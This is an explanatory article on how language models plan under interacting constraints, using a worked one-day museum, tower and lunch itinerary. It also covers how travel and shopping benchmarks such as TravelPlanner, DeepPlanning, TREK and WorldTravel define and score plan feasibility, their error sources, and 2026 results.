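# Language models and planning under several interacting constraints: how often plans are feasible, and why the rate falls as constraints are added

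## What makes a set of constraints interact?

Planning under constraints means choosing actions that reach a goal within limits on money, time, place or other resources, as in arranging a holiday, an exam timetable or a large shopping order. People now use language models for such planning, and researchers have built tests that measure how often the resulting plans would work. The success rate depends a good deal on whether the constraints interact, meaning that a choice that satisfies one constraint removes options for satisfying another.

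Poole and Mackworth (2023), in the *6.2 Forward Planning* section of their artificial intelligence textbook, define a plan as a sequence of actions that achieves a goal from a given starting state. In tests of language models, the plan is usually an itinerary with times and prices, or a shopping list.

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce new text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a trip request, where the model uses what it has learned about geography, transport and food to write an itinerary. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, which takes more computation per answer. Developers can also turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser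 or a booking database and letting it work towards a goal over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an agent as acting with little to no human oversight.

A solver is an older kind of program that requires its user to state the constraints formally, as equations, inequalities or tables of permitted combinations. It then searches systematically until it finds a solution or proves that none exists. Sample code in Google's documentation for its solver library OR-Tools prints the total cost if the solver reports an optimal or feasible solution, and otherwise prints that it found none. A language model takes the request in ordinary words, which is far more convenient, but its answer isn't guaranteed to be correct.

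### A day with a museum, a tower and lunch

Suppose a visitor has one day in a city and wants to see a museum, go up a tower, eat lunch and catch a train.

| Stop | Length | Possible start | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 2 hours | 10:00 or 14:00 | €20 |
| Tower | 1 hour | 10:00 or 13:00 | €15 |
| Lunch | 1 hour | any time, so long as the meal falls between 12:00 and 14:00 | €25 |

Walking between any two of these places, or from any of them to the station, takes 30 minutes. The visitor must reach the station by 16:30 and has 60 euros to spend.

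Each of these conditions is a constraint. The textbook section *4.1 Variables and Constraints* gives the formal version. A problem has a set of variables (here the three starting times), a domain for each variable (the values it can take, such as 10:00 and 14:00 for the museum) and a set of constraints, each of which is true or false for any choice of values. A solution gives every variable a value and makes every constraint true. The variables that a constraint involves are its scope. The museum's entry times have a scope of one variable. A walk has a scope of two, since it ties the start of one visit to the end of another. *WorldTravel* (2026), a set of 150 travel-planning tasks from ByteDance, puts the rule for any two consecutive activities like this:

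start of the next activity ≥ end of the previous one + travel time + arrival buffer

The buffer allows for security checks and queues. In the example, the buffer is zero and travel always takes 30 minutes. The budget has the widest scope because every purchase counts towards it.

All the constraints in the example are hard, meaning that breaking one makes the whole plan unusable. A visitor who gets to the station at 16:40, for instance, has missed the train. A soft constraint is a preference or quality target, such as a quiet table, and only makes a usable plan better or worse. The textbook treats a soft constraint as a cost to keep low, and notes in *4.8 Optimization* that one can model a hard constraint as an infinite cost. Which constraints are hard depends partly on who sets the task. In *WorldTravel*, entry slots, opening hours, visit lengths and travel times are hard, while picking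 the right ticket type and hotel is soft, though a traveller with little money might consider the ticket type a hard constraint.

People also leave constraints out of their requests. *ATLAS* (2025), a travel-planning system in which several language models work together, separates explicit constraints, such as a budget or dates, from implicit ones that follow from common sense and physical reality, such as the fact that a visitor cannot be in two places at once. The model can discover other implicit constraints only by looking something up. *DEEPPLANNING* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes travel tasks in which a key attraction is closed on the planned day, and shopping tasks in which the model has to retrieve the customer's clothing size. Other implicit constraints depend on who is making the request. In *WorldTravel*, a thorough museum visit with children takes at least three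 hours, whatever the request says about timing.

### Four combinations, one plan

Two entry times for the museum and two for the tower make four combinations.

If both visits are booked for 10:00, they clash. If the tower is booked for 13:00 and the museum for 14:00, the visitor leaves the tower at 14:00 and reaches the museum at 14:30, half an hour late.

Visiting the museum at 10:00 and the tower at 13:00 looks much better, but it leaves no time for lunch. The museum visit ends at 12:00, and walking to the restaurant and then to the tower takes the whole hour in between. Lunch after the tower does not work either, because the tower visit ends at 14:00, when the restaurant stops serving, and the visitor would not get there until 14:30.

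The only remaining option is to visit the tower at 10:00 and the museum at 14:00. The visitor comes down from the tower at 11:00, reaches the restaurant at 11:30, eats from 12:00 to 13:00, gets to the museum at 13:30 and waits for the 14:00 entry. The visitor leaves the museum at 16:00 and walks to the station, arriving at 16:30, exactly on time. The day costs 20 + 15 + 25 = 60 euros, exactly the budget.

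The 10:00 museum slot fits with the tower alone (museum at 10:00, tower at 13:00, station at 14:30) and with lunch alone (museum at 10:00, lunch at 12:30, station at 14:00), but not with both. Lunch rules out the 13:00 tower slot, because a visitor who has to be at the tower from 13:00 to 14:00 cannot also fit in an hour's meal between 12:00 and 14:00. The tower visit therefore has to be at 10:00, and the museum has to wait until 14:00. The restaurant's hours determine when the visitor sees the museum, even though lunch and an early museum visit are compatible with each other.

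Someone who fills the day from the morning onwards, always taking the earliest slot, books the museum for 10:00 and ruins the plan with that first decision, though nothing looks wrong until lunchtime. The same textbook, in *Chapter 6 Deterministic Planning*, explains that what an agent should do at any time depends on what it will do later. In a Paris example from *WorldTravel*, a 10:00 entry to the Louvre and a gallery that closes at 13:00 leave a narrow window for lunch before a 15:20 cutoff for the Eurostar train. *WorldTravel* calls constraints "tightly coupled" when one commitment restricts the timing of everything that follows. It creates this coupling by design, blocking time slots and adjusting ticket availability, often until only one valid itinerary remains.

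The visitor can start lunch at any time from 12:00 to 12:30, and every one of those plans is feasible, meaning that it meets all the hard constraints. An optimal plan is a feasible plan that also does best on the soft constraints. If the visitor prefers to eat late, lunch at 12:30 is optimal and lunch at 12:00 is only feasible. Checking that a plan is feasible requires only the plan and the constraints, but checking that it is optimal requires comparing it with other plans, as *4.8 Optimization* explains. In the shopping tasks of Zhang and colleagues, for example, the cheapest basket may contain a more expensive item because the higher price qualifies the basket for a coupon. Comparing prices one item at a time would miss that basket.

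### Local and global constraints

Some constraints do not interact at all. Helmert (2025), in *D6. Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, a University of Basel lecture, draws a point for each variable and a line between two points wherever a constraint links them. If the drawing falls into separate pieces, one can solve each piece alone and combine the solutions. His example is a map of Australia on which neighbouring states must have different colours. Tasmania is an island with no neighbours, so its colour does not affect the colours of the other states.

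Thirty variables with two values each allow 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 combinations. If the variables fall into three groups of ten, and no constraint links variables in different groups, each group can be solved separately, leaving only 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 combinations to consider.

A link between two choices makes interaction possible but does not guarantee it. A budget links every purchase in a trip, yet a 500-euro budget would not restrict the visitor in the example. Even the 60-euro budget does not help choose among the four combinations, because the three stops cost the same at any hour. It starts to matter only when another constraint forces an extra expense.

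Researchers often sort constraints by how much of the plan they cover. Local constraints, such as a restaurant's serving hours or a request for a hotel with a washing machine, apply to one step, while global constraints apply to the whole plan. Zhang and colleagues list three kinds of global constraint for travel: time (visits must not overlap and must respect opening hours), space (the traveller must be able to get from each place to the next) and budget. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) uses a similar division. Its method plans several parts of a trip in parallel, each with its own local constraints, and keeps a running total of what they use from a shared budget.

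Splitting a trip's global budget into equal daily allowances fails because spending is uneven across days. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), which describes a planning system for multi-day trips, reports that the days of departure and return typically use 40–50% of the budget, mostly because of flights and lodging. Equal shares are therefore too small on those days and too large on the others.

Researchers can disagree about how strongly the constraints in a given test interact. *HiMAP-Travel* describes the tasks in TravelPlanner, a widely used benchmark from 2024, as coupled because the days share a budget, a rule against repeats applies across the whole trip, and early choices can leave later days with no options. *WorldTravel* places the same benchmark among those that a planner can solve greedily, by taking whatever looks best at each step. The two descriptions are probably about different resources.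 TravelPlanner schedules by the day and not by the minute, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so a long lunch cannot make a traveller miss a timed entry later that day. However, spending on one day can still leave too little money for another.

### When no plan exists

Now suppose the visitor's train leaves earlier, so the deadline at the station is 16:15 instead of 16:30. Three of the four combinations already failed for reasons unrelated to the station, so they still fail. In the fourth, the visitor leaves the museum at 16:00 and arrives on foot at 16:30, which is too late. A taxi would arrive just in time, at 16:15, but its 5-euro fare would bring the day's cost to 65 euros and break the budget, so no plan is left.

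Time and money are coupled here because the choice between walking and taking a taxi affects both. Walking keeps the visitor within budget but is too slow to catch the train, which the visitor could catch only by overspending on a taxi. A planner that checked the timetable before adding up the prices would find a schedule that works, then discover that the visitor cannot afford it.

A request is unsolvable if no plan can meet all its constraints together. In the example, no single constraint causes this, and changing any one of several would make a plan possible. With 65 euros, the visitor could take the taxi. If the restaurant served until 15:30, the visitor could see the museum at 10:00 and the tower at 13:00, eat at 14:30 and walk to the station by 16:00. Without the tower, the visitor could go to the museum early, eat at 12:30 and have 15 euros and more than two hours to spare. But each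 of these changes the request, so the choice is the visitor's. A plan that breaks a constraint without telling the visitor does not solve the original problem.

Requests can also be unsolvable for simpler reasons. *TREK* (2026), a benchmark for travel-planning agents, includes 267 impossible tasks, a third of its total, split evenly among three causes. Some name a hotel, attraction or type of car that is not in the benchmark's database. Some require a flight between two cities that no flight connects. The rest set a budget below the cost of the cheapest possible plan. In the first two groups, one demand is impossible by itself, and a single lookup can reveal this. The budget cases are closer to the visitor's problem, because showing that the budget is too small requires knowing the lowest cost of the whole trip. However, they involve no timing conflicts, and *TREK* leaves conflicts over opening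 hours as a possible extension.

Ordinary administrative problems can also have constraints that look reasonable but cannot all be satisfied. *4.8 Optimization* describes exam scheduling at the University of British Columbia, where in one term 30,000 students were taking exams in 1,700 course sections, with 52 time slots and 274 rooms available. No timetable could meet the obvious hard constraint that no student should have two exams at the same time. When the university began to use an AI system, the hard limit was 30 such conflicts per section, and the total number of conflicts became a soft constraint for the system to minimize.

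## How do evaluations decide that a plan is feasible?

Researchers usually use a program to decide whether a plan is feasible, because an itinerary can contain dozens of times and prices and a benchmark can have a thousand tasks. The program can check only what its designers have prepared it to check, and they start that preparation before any model receives the request.

For a travel task, the designers pick a departure city, a destination and dates, and add constraints such as a budget or a type of room. A language model then turns this record into a request in everyday language. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to produce 1,225 requests this way. Because the designers record the constraints before the model writes the request, the evaluation program can check a plan against those exact constraints.

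The designers also build a closed database, which the model searches through tools. TravelPlanner's database holds almost four million records, nearly all of them flights, and the model has 30 steps to search it and deliver a plan. The records never change, so every model gets the same problem, and a program can look up any hotel that a plan names. Xie and colleagues also ran a simpler mode, in which the model receives the necessary information with the request and only has to plan.

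The model usually returns its plan as text, and the next step converts it into fixed fields. In the DeepPlanning benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ask for one line per activity. The 10:00 tower visit from the example above would become something like "start 10:00, end 11:00, type attraction, name Tower, price 15 euros".

Small programs called checkers then each test one constraint, returning 1 if the plan meets it and 0 if not. Some checkers need more care than others. Under DeepPlanning's budget rules, for example, ticket prices are per person, hotel prices are per room per night, and taxi fares are per car of up to four people, so five travellers pay for two taxis.

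The last step combines the results. If v₁ to vₖ are the results for a plan's k constraints, then:

feasible = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ

The product is 1 only if every factor is 1.

### Thirteen out of fifteen

Of three plans for the day with the museum and the tower, plan A is the feasible one. It has the tower at 10:00, lunch at 12:00 and the museum at 14:00. Plan B has the museum at 10:00 and the tower at 13:00, and skips lunch. Plan C is the same as plan A, except that the visitor takes the 5-euro taxi to the station.

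| Constraint | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits start at a possible entry time | met | met | met |
| Enough time to get from stop to stop | met | met | met |
| An hour's lunch between 12:00 and 14:00 | met | broken | met |
| At the station by 16:30 | met | met | met |
| At most 60 euros | met | met | broken |
| Constraints met | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The plans together meet 13 of 15 constraints, so the per-constraint rate is 87%. Only plan A meets all five, so the feasibility rate is one in three, or 33%.

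The gap depends on how the failures are spread across plans. If plan B had both left out lunch and exceeded the budget, and plan C had met every constraint, the per-constraint rate would still be 87%, but the feasibility rate would be 67%. The per-constraint rate alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

### What TravelPlanner checks

TravelPlanner has 13 constraints. Xie and colleagues class eight as commonsense constraints, which are not stated in the request, and five as hard constraints, which come from the traveller's stated wishes.

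| Constraint | What the plan must do |
|---|---|
| *Commonsense* | |
| Within sandbox | Use only information that is in the database |
| Complete information | Leave out nothing essential, such as a night's accommodation |
| Within current city | Keep each day's activities in that day's city |
| Reasonable city route | Change cities in a sensible way |
| Diverse restaurants | Never repeat a restaurant |
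| Diverse attractions | Never repeat an attraction |
| Non-conflicting transport | Avoid combinations such as flying and driving one's own car |
| Minimum nights stay | Stay as many nights as the accommodation requires |
| *Hard* | |
| Budget | Keep the whole trip within the limit |
| Room rule | Respect needs affected by house rules, for example on pets or smoking |
| Room type | Book the type requested, such as a private room |
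| Cuisine | Include the cuisines requested |
| Transport | Avoid flights, or avoid driving, if the traveller says so |

The easiest requests state only a budget, and the more difficult ones add other wishes from the list.

"Hard" has a narrower meaning here than in the previous section, where it would cover all 13 constraints because a plan that breaks any applicable one fails. A plan with two dinners at the same restaurant fails just as an over-budget plan does, though many travellers would mind the repeated restaurant much less. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people define common sense differently and that the list reflects their own consensus.

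Because TravelPlanner schedules by the day, a plan with the museum at 10:00, lunch, and the tower at 13:00 could pass all 13 checks even though it leaves no time to eat. A benchmark counts a plan as feasible if it passes the checks its designers wrote, so the traveller may still find a problem that the designers did not think of or chose to leave out.

Xie and colleagues report two rates for each group of constraints:

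averaged pass rate = constraints met in all plans ÷ constraints that apply in all plans

all-or-nothing pass rate = plans that meet every constraint in the group ÷ all plans

TravelPlanner calls these the micro and macro pass rates. Its feasibility measure, the final pass rate, is the share of plans that meet every constraint in both groups. This rate therefore cannot exceed the lower of the two macro pass rates, and it may be far below both. For example, when GPT-4-Turbo planned with all the information supplied, 15.2% of its plans met all the commonsense constraints and 23.1% met all the hard ones, but only 4.4% met both sets.

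The averaged rate can be fairly high even when no plan is feasible. Xie and colleagues also tested a simple search program that chose options by cost. On the 1,000 test requests, its plans met 72.0% of the commonsense constraints, but none met all eight.

These definitions also help readers spot mistakes in published tables. The same eight commonsense constraints apply to every plan, so the averaged rate for that group cannot be lower than the all-or-nothing rate. *HiMAP-Travel* lists the planning system ATLAS with an averaged rate of 48.33% and an all-or-nothing rate of 88.54% on the validation requests. That is impossible, so the two numbers were probably swapped.

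### How other benchmarks define success

*WorldTravel* uses three measures:

feasibility rate = tasks with a feasible itinerary ÷ all tasks

violation rate = 1 − the average, over all tasks, of (hard constraints met ÷ hard constraints in the task)

optimality among feasible plans = the average, over feasible itineraries, of (soft constraints met ÷ soft constraints in the task)

For the three plans above, the violation rate is 1 − (1 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3, or 13%, which is 100% minus the 87% per-constraint rate. The two methods give different results when tasks have different numbers of constraints. Suppose one plan meets 5 of 10 constraints and another meets 20 of 20. Pooling the constraints, as TravelPlanner does, gives 25 out of 30, or 83%. Averaging the two tasks' rates gives 75%, and so a violation rate of 25%, because both tasks count equally.

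The third measure, the optimality score, needs more caution because it covers only feasible itineraries. The 60% that *WorldTravel* reports for Qwen-3-A235B in its text-only setting comes from four itineraries. Two models' scores also cover different tasks, and a weak model may have succeeded only on the easier ones, so the measure is a poor basis for ranking models.

In DeepPlanning's travel tasks, Zhang and colleagues divide common sense into eight dimensions with 21 checks:

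- **Route:** the trip has the right length, returns to its starting point and has no gaps between cities.
- **Database:** the accommodation, attractions, meals and transport all exist there.
- **Structure:** each day has the meals and sights it needs, and a hotel at the end where one is required.
- **Timing:** activities do not overlap, and transfers take a realistic time.
- **Opening hours:** visits and meals fall within them and avoid closing days.
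- **Duration:** visits and meals are neither too short nor too long.
- **Cost:** the model has added up the bill correctly.
- **Variety:** restaurants and attractions differ.

DeepPlanning gives a plan one eighth of a point for each dimension in which it passes every check. The plan also gets a personalized score of 1 if it meets all the wishes in the request and 0 otherwise. The composite score is the average of the dimension total and the personalized score. Case accuracy, DeepPlanning's version of the feasibility rate, counts only plans with full marks on both.

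An itinerary whose only error is a museum visit on the museum's closing day has a commonsense score of 0.875, a personalized score of 1 and a composite score of about 0.94, but it adds nothing to case accuracy. Failing the whole plan seems right for a closed museum. It is more debatable for an error in the cost dimension, because a traveller could follow an itinerary that stays within budget even if the model added up the bill incorrectly.

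In DeepPlanning's shopping tasks, the program instead compares the model's basket with one reference basket. The match score is the share of reference products that the model found, and case accuracy requires all the products to match. The model is told to find the lowest total price, so case accuracy is closer to a test of optimality than of feasibility. A basket can contain everything the customer asked for, within budget, and still fail because a cheaper one exists.

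*TREK* scores plans on nine dimensions. Five concern what the traveller needs. The plan must include everything requested, stay within budget, meet needs that follow from who is travelling, and cover the destinations, which counts as two dimensions, one for trips to a single city and one for trips to several. Three concern whether the traveller could carry out the plan. Everything in it must exist in the database, visits must fall within opening hours, and the traveller must be able to reach each stop in time. The ninth applies only to impossible requests, where the right answer is a refusal with the correct reason.

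A program does all the scoring, without a language model, even for unstated needs. *TREK* assigns required facilities to each of 13 types of traveller, such as families with children, and the program checks whether the model's bookings include them. This makes the score exactly repeatable, but it represents a family's needs only as entries in a database.

Some of *TREK*'s dimensions give partial credit. The budget score falls as e^(−4 × overspend), so a plan 25% over budget gets 0.37 and one 50% over gets 0.14. But the headline measure, the task-perfect rate, counts a task only if the answer scores 1.0 on every dimension that applies. Lowering that threshold to 0.95 would change no model's total by more than one task.

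*TREK*'s most useful feature is a reference answer for each of its 800 tasks that scores 1.0 under the same program. The answer is a plan for the 533 solvable tasks and a refusal for the others. These answers show that every task labelled solvable can be solved and that no two checkers contradict each other. They also prove that the program accepts at least one good plan for each solvable task, but the program might still reject other good plans. *TREK* is therefore not quite justified in attributing every gap between a model's score and 1.0 to the agent.

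| Benchmark | Name of its feasibility rate | Checks times of day? | Checks a spending limit? | Accepts any plan that passes the checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | Final pass rate | no | yes | yes |
| *WorldTravel* | Feasibility rate | yes | no, costs are soft constraints | yes |
| DeepPlanning, travel | Case accuracy | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepPlanning, shopping | Case accuracy | does not apply | yes | no, one reference basket |
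| *TREK* | Task-perfect rate | yes | yes | yes |

Benchmarks define feasibility so differently that a model that scores 40% on one and 20% on another does not necessarily plan half as well in the second setting.

### When the converter or the format gets in the way

The conversion step can introduce errors, because a language model often does it. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, and Zhang and colleagues used Qwen-Plus. If the converter drops a hotel or changes a price, the checkers evaluate a plan that the tested model never wrote. *TREK* raises this point about TravelPlanner.

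DeepPlanning's instructions to its converter contain such an error. They require a precise conversion with nothing added or left out, but the input and output of their worked example don't match. In the input, a traveller goes from Hangzhou to Beijing and stays at the Beijing Jinlin Hotel for 694 yuan a night. In the output, the traveller comes from Shanghai, and the accommodation field lists the Beijing Wangfujing Mandarin Oriental Hotel at 1,000 yuan. A converter that imitated this example could push a plan over its budget. A capable model may well follow the written instruction and ignore the example, so the error may not have affected any scores.

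Designers can avoid the converter by making the tested model fill in the fixed fields itself. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) did this for 1,000 everyday planning problems written in Bangla. However, format errors then count as planning failures. Gemma 3, a model from Google, broke the required format in 70.3% of its answers. Its overall score of 8.5% therefore reflects its trouble with the format at least as much as its planning, though only 28.6% of its correctly formatted answers were right.

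### Errors in the answer key

Benchmarks that compare a plan with a reference answer can misjudge the plan if the reference is wrong. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues released version 1.1 of DeepPlanning, which corrected the answers to some shopping questions and changed several tasks. The shopping case accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort rose from 54.2% in the January paper to 61.4% in the new version. The update left its travel scores unchanged.

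The correction also affected the ranking. In January GPT-5.2 led Gemini 3 Flash on shopping by 2.5 points, and in March it was 0.2 points behind. GPT-5 fell from 44.2% to 42.1%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking rose from 10.6% to 38.0%. That rise equals about 33 of the 120 tasks, which seems like a lot when only a subset of the answers was corrected. Since the tasks changed along with the answer key, nobody can tell from the published scores how much of any shift came from the wrong answers alone.

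### Feasible plans that count as wrong

Even a correct reference answer can cause a program to reject feasible plans if the program accepts only that answer. In the museum example, checkers accept any lunch that starts between 12:00 and 12:30, but a program that compares each plan with one reference, say lunch at 12:00, rejects lunch at 12:10.

Masud and colleagues try to give each problem only one right answer by stating what the model should optimize and how it should break ties. They then require an exact match. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 98.7%, missing 13 of 1,000 problems. It said that six solvable problems had no solution, and it gave a plan for one unsolvable problem. In the other six, its plan differed from the reference, and Masud and colleagues checked these plans by hand.

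Four of those six plans were feasible. Three of them were also optimal on the stated objective but failed a tie-break. In two of these, the model scheduled a check on a later working day when an earlier one was free. The fourth feasible plan sent one sack too many by an expensive river route, which raised the transport cost from 6,925 to 6,960 taka. The other two plans broke a hard constraint. One started an ultrasound 40 minutes after a blood test, when the problem required a 45-minute wait.

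Counting the four plans as feasible would raise the model's rate on the 744 solvable problems only slightly, from 98.4% to 98.9%, but it would remove four of the model's 12 errors. Masud and colleagues also checked a sample of 50 wrong plans from Qwen3.5-2B, a much weaker model, and found that 49 broke a hard constraint. Exact match is therefore a good stand-in for feasibility when models are weak. As models approach a perfect score, a growing share of the plans marked wrong may be feasible.

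### Puzzles that nobody can solve

An unsolvable task can also distort a score if the program treats every answer to it as a failure. A 2025 dispute over river-crossing puzzles concerned this problem. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models several kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes. In one kind, pairs of one actor and one agent must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. A simulator checked the moves, and the model had to get the whole sequence right. For the larger groups, the boat held three people.

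In a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds only three. A model that correctly said the puzzle was impossible would have scored zero, the same as a model that broke the rules.

The objection is sound, but it does not explain all the failures. In the Apple tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with only solvable puzzles and found that models could solve some with more than 100 pairs. Puzzles of that size need a boat with at least four places, which makes them easy because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and they can repeat this until everyone is across. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of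 difficulty, which weakens any conclusion drawn from a graph of success against size.

Travel benchmarks guard against the same mistake. For TravelPlanner, 20 graduate students wrote plans for the requests, and each request needed at least one plan that passed the evaluation program. *TREK* reports its unsolvable tasks separately from the solvable ones. Combining them into one score can instead make a program look better than it is, since one that called every BANGLAPLAN problem unsolvable would score 25.6%.

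### How much of a score is luck?

Even with perfect checkers, a benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks that its designers could have written. With a different sample, the same model would get a somewhat different score. The usual estimate of this sampling error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the measured rate and n is the number of tasks. The factor 1.96 gives a 95% interval, meaning that if researchers repeated the test with many new samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

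*WorldTravel* reports a feasibility rate of 32.67% for GPT-5.2 in its text-only setting, or 49 of 150 tasks. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3267 × 0.6733 ÷ 150) = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 40%. In the same ranking, GPT-5.1 has 25 feasible plans and Gemini 3 Pro has 22, a difference that could easily be chance.

Rates from smaller samples are much less certain. One *WorldTravel* experiment used 30 tasks to test whether models plan better when they receive all the times and opening hours in a structured list. GPT-5.2 solved 11 tasks with the list and 11 without it. A rate of 11 in 30 has a margin of about 17 points, so the true rate could be 20% or 50%. Comparing the same tasks with and without the list removes some of this uncertainty, but each task still changes the rate by 3.3 points. Doubao-1.8-Pro's rate fell by 10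 points in this experiment because it solved one task instead of four.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. At a rate of 32.67%, TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests would reduce the margin to about 3 percentage points. The formula also fails for rates near 0% or 100%. If a model solves none of 150 tasks, the formula gives a margin of zero, although a model with a true rate of 2% would solve none of them about one time in twenty.

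The real uncertainty is often larger than the formula gives. The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but *WorldTravel* has 30 tasks in each of five cities, and tasks in the same city can share museums and restaurants. It also leaves out random variation in training. *HiMAP-Travel* retrained DeepTravel, an earlier travel planner, with four different random seeds, and DeepTravel's final pass rate on TravelPlanner's test requests ranged from 32.5% to 50.4%. A model's answers can also vary between attempts, so Zhang and colleagues run each DeepPlanning task four times and average the results. Averaging reduces the effect of that variation, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few tasks.

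## How often do current models meet every constraint, and which do they miss?

In February 2024, Xie and colleagues published the first results on TravelPlanner. Their GPT-4-Turbo agent produced a feasible plan for 0.6% of the test requests. The best retrained version of DeepTravel has since reached 50.4% on the same requests, and *TREK* notes that systems that pass the constraints to a solver also score far above the GPT-4-Turbo agent. Researchers have also built new benchmarks, some with schedules that run to the minute or needs the request leaves unstated. The best published results on the main benchmarks of 2026 range from about a third of the tasks to nearly all of them.

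| Benchmark | Best model tested | Date | Tasks | Feasibility rate | How the model gets its information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPlanning, travel | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 120, each in Chinese and English | 61.5% | searches with tools |
| DeepPlanning, shopping | Gemini 3 Flash | March 2026 | 120 | 61.6% | searches with tools |
| *TREK* | GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 533 solvable | 46.2% | searches with tools |
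| *WorldTravel*, text-only | GPT-5.2 | 2026 | 150 | 32.7% | reads it as text |
| *BANGLAPLAN* | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2026 | 744 solvable | 98.4% | has it in the problem |

Each row shows the best model that the researchers tested, and they tested different sets of models. DeepPlanning's ranking is from March 2026 and the *TREK* results are from July, so neither covers the models that companies released in the autumn. Developers don't always report scores on these benchmarks for new models. Qwen, the Alibaba team that built DeepPlanning, reported results on 25 benchmarks in its August 2026 Qwen3.8-27B model card (a document describing a released model), but DeepPlanning was not among them.

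Two papers from the autumn use DeepPlanning, but they compare methods rather than rank the strongest models. *HyperMCTS* (2026) tests different search procedures with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two mid-sized Qwen models, while *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) uses small models that run on the researchers' own machines. The best models of December 2026 can probably do better than the table suggests. Claude Opus went from 22.7% to 61.5% on DeepPlanning's travel tasks between versions 4.5 and 4.6, so scores can change a lot in nine months.

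### DeepPlanning: from 35.0% to 61.5%

Each travel task in DeepPlanning comes with nine search tools and its own database, which holds an average of 7,708 records of real trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions in Chinese cities. The shopping databases average only 171 invented records, but the model has 15 tools to search them and manage coupons. Zhang and colleagues allow up to 400 tool calls per task. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort made about 224 calls in an average travel task, three times as many as Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking on.

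The plans are long as well. Zhang and colleagues give a sample itinerary for three people who take the train from Hefei to Nanjing and stay one night. It has 28 entries, each with a start and end time, followed by a four-part bill totalling 2,923 yuan. Trips in the benchmark last two to seven days.

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 at high effort had the best travel score, 35.0%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking (22.7%) and GPT-5 (18.9%). By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 61.5%. With 120 tasks, the margin of error from the previous section is about 9 points for each of the top two scores, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 26.5-point gap between them.

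Scores drop sharply below the top few models. The March ranking has 22 entries, including some models listed both with thinking on and with it off. On travel, 15 entries score below 10%, and half score below 3%. Shopping scores are less uneven, with 20 entries above 20%.

Reasoning accounts for much of the difference in travel. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.4% without it, and Opus 4.5 fell from 22.7% to 6.7% with thinking off. The newer Qwen 3.5 Plus is an exception, scoring 25.0% with thinking and 26.3% without, but a gap that small means little. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, scores on DeepPlanning's travel tasks varied so much from run to run that the researchers disregard any difference below 3.5 points between two four-run averages. They used subsets of 48 and 72 tasks, so the threshold for all 120 may be a little lower. Even so, Gemini 3 Flash's 0.2-point lead over GPT-5.2 in shopping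 is surely too small to separate them.

### Every wish granted, and still not feasible

Zhang and colleagues' leaderboard also shows where the travel plans fail. The personalized score is the share of plans that meet every wish in the request. Subtracting case accuracy from this score gives the share that meet every wish but fail a commonsense check.

| Outcome of the travel plan | Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | GPT-5.2, high effort | Claude Opus 4.6 |
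|---|---|---|---|
| Meets everything | 22.7% | 35.0% | 61.5% |
| Meets every wish but fails a commonsense check | 48.2% | 48.3% | 18.8% |
| Misses at least one wish | 29.1% | 16.7% | 19.7% |

Nearly half of GPT-5.2's plans met all of the traveller's wishes but still failed, for instance because two activities overlapped or a restaurant was closed. Opus 4.6 missed wishes slightly more often than GPT-5.2, so its whole lead comes from producing fewer plans of this kind (the middle row).

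Oddly, Opus 4.6 does not break fewer commonsense constraints overall. Its plans pass 86.1% of the eight commonsense dimensions on average, and GPT-5.2's pass 88.5%. That works out to 1.1 failed dimensions per plan for Opus 4.6 and 0.9 for GPT-5.2. The errors are just spread differently:

failed dimensions per infeasible plan = failed dimensions per plan ÷ share of plans that are infeasible

For Opus 4.6 this is 1.11 ÷ 0.385 = 2.9, and for GPT-5.2 it is 0.92 ÷ 0.65 = 1.4. GPT-5.2's failed plans are typically near misses, whereas Opus 4.6's plans tend either to work or to fail in several ways at once. The leaderboard doesn't explain the difference, but some of Opus 4.6's runs may have ended without a complete plan, which would fail many dimensions together. Opus 4.6 is the better choice for someone who wants to use a plan as it stands, but someone who always reviews and corrects the plan might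 find GPT-5.2's failures easier to fix.

### What went wrong in 140 failed runs

Zhang and colleagues classified the errors in 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking, 80 from travel and 60 from shopping.

Some errors arose before planning began, because the model had not looked up information it needed. In travel plans this was often the distance or travel time between two places, and the model skipped these lookups more often when the trip had more attractions. The printed Nanjing itinerary allows five minutes to cover 40 metres to lunch, but lists no transfer between an afternoon at Laomendong and dinner at a teahouse. The free hour before dinner may be enough for the journey, but nothing in the plan confirms it. At other times the model found the right fact but copied it wrongly, so a price of 100 yuan became 150 in the itinerary.

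A second group of errors involved implicit constraints that appear in the search results. For example, the model might book a flight for four people when only two tickets are left, or plan a visit on a day when the attraction is closed. The annotators counted 86 such errors in travel and 21 in shopping.

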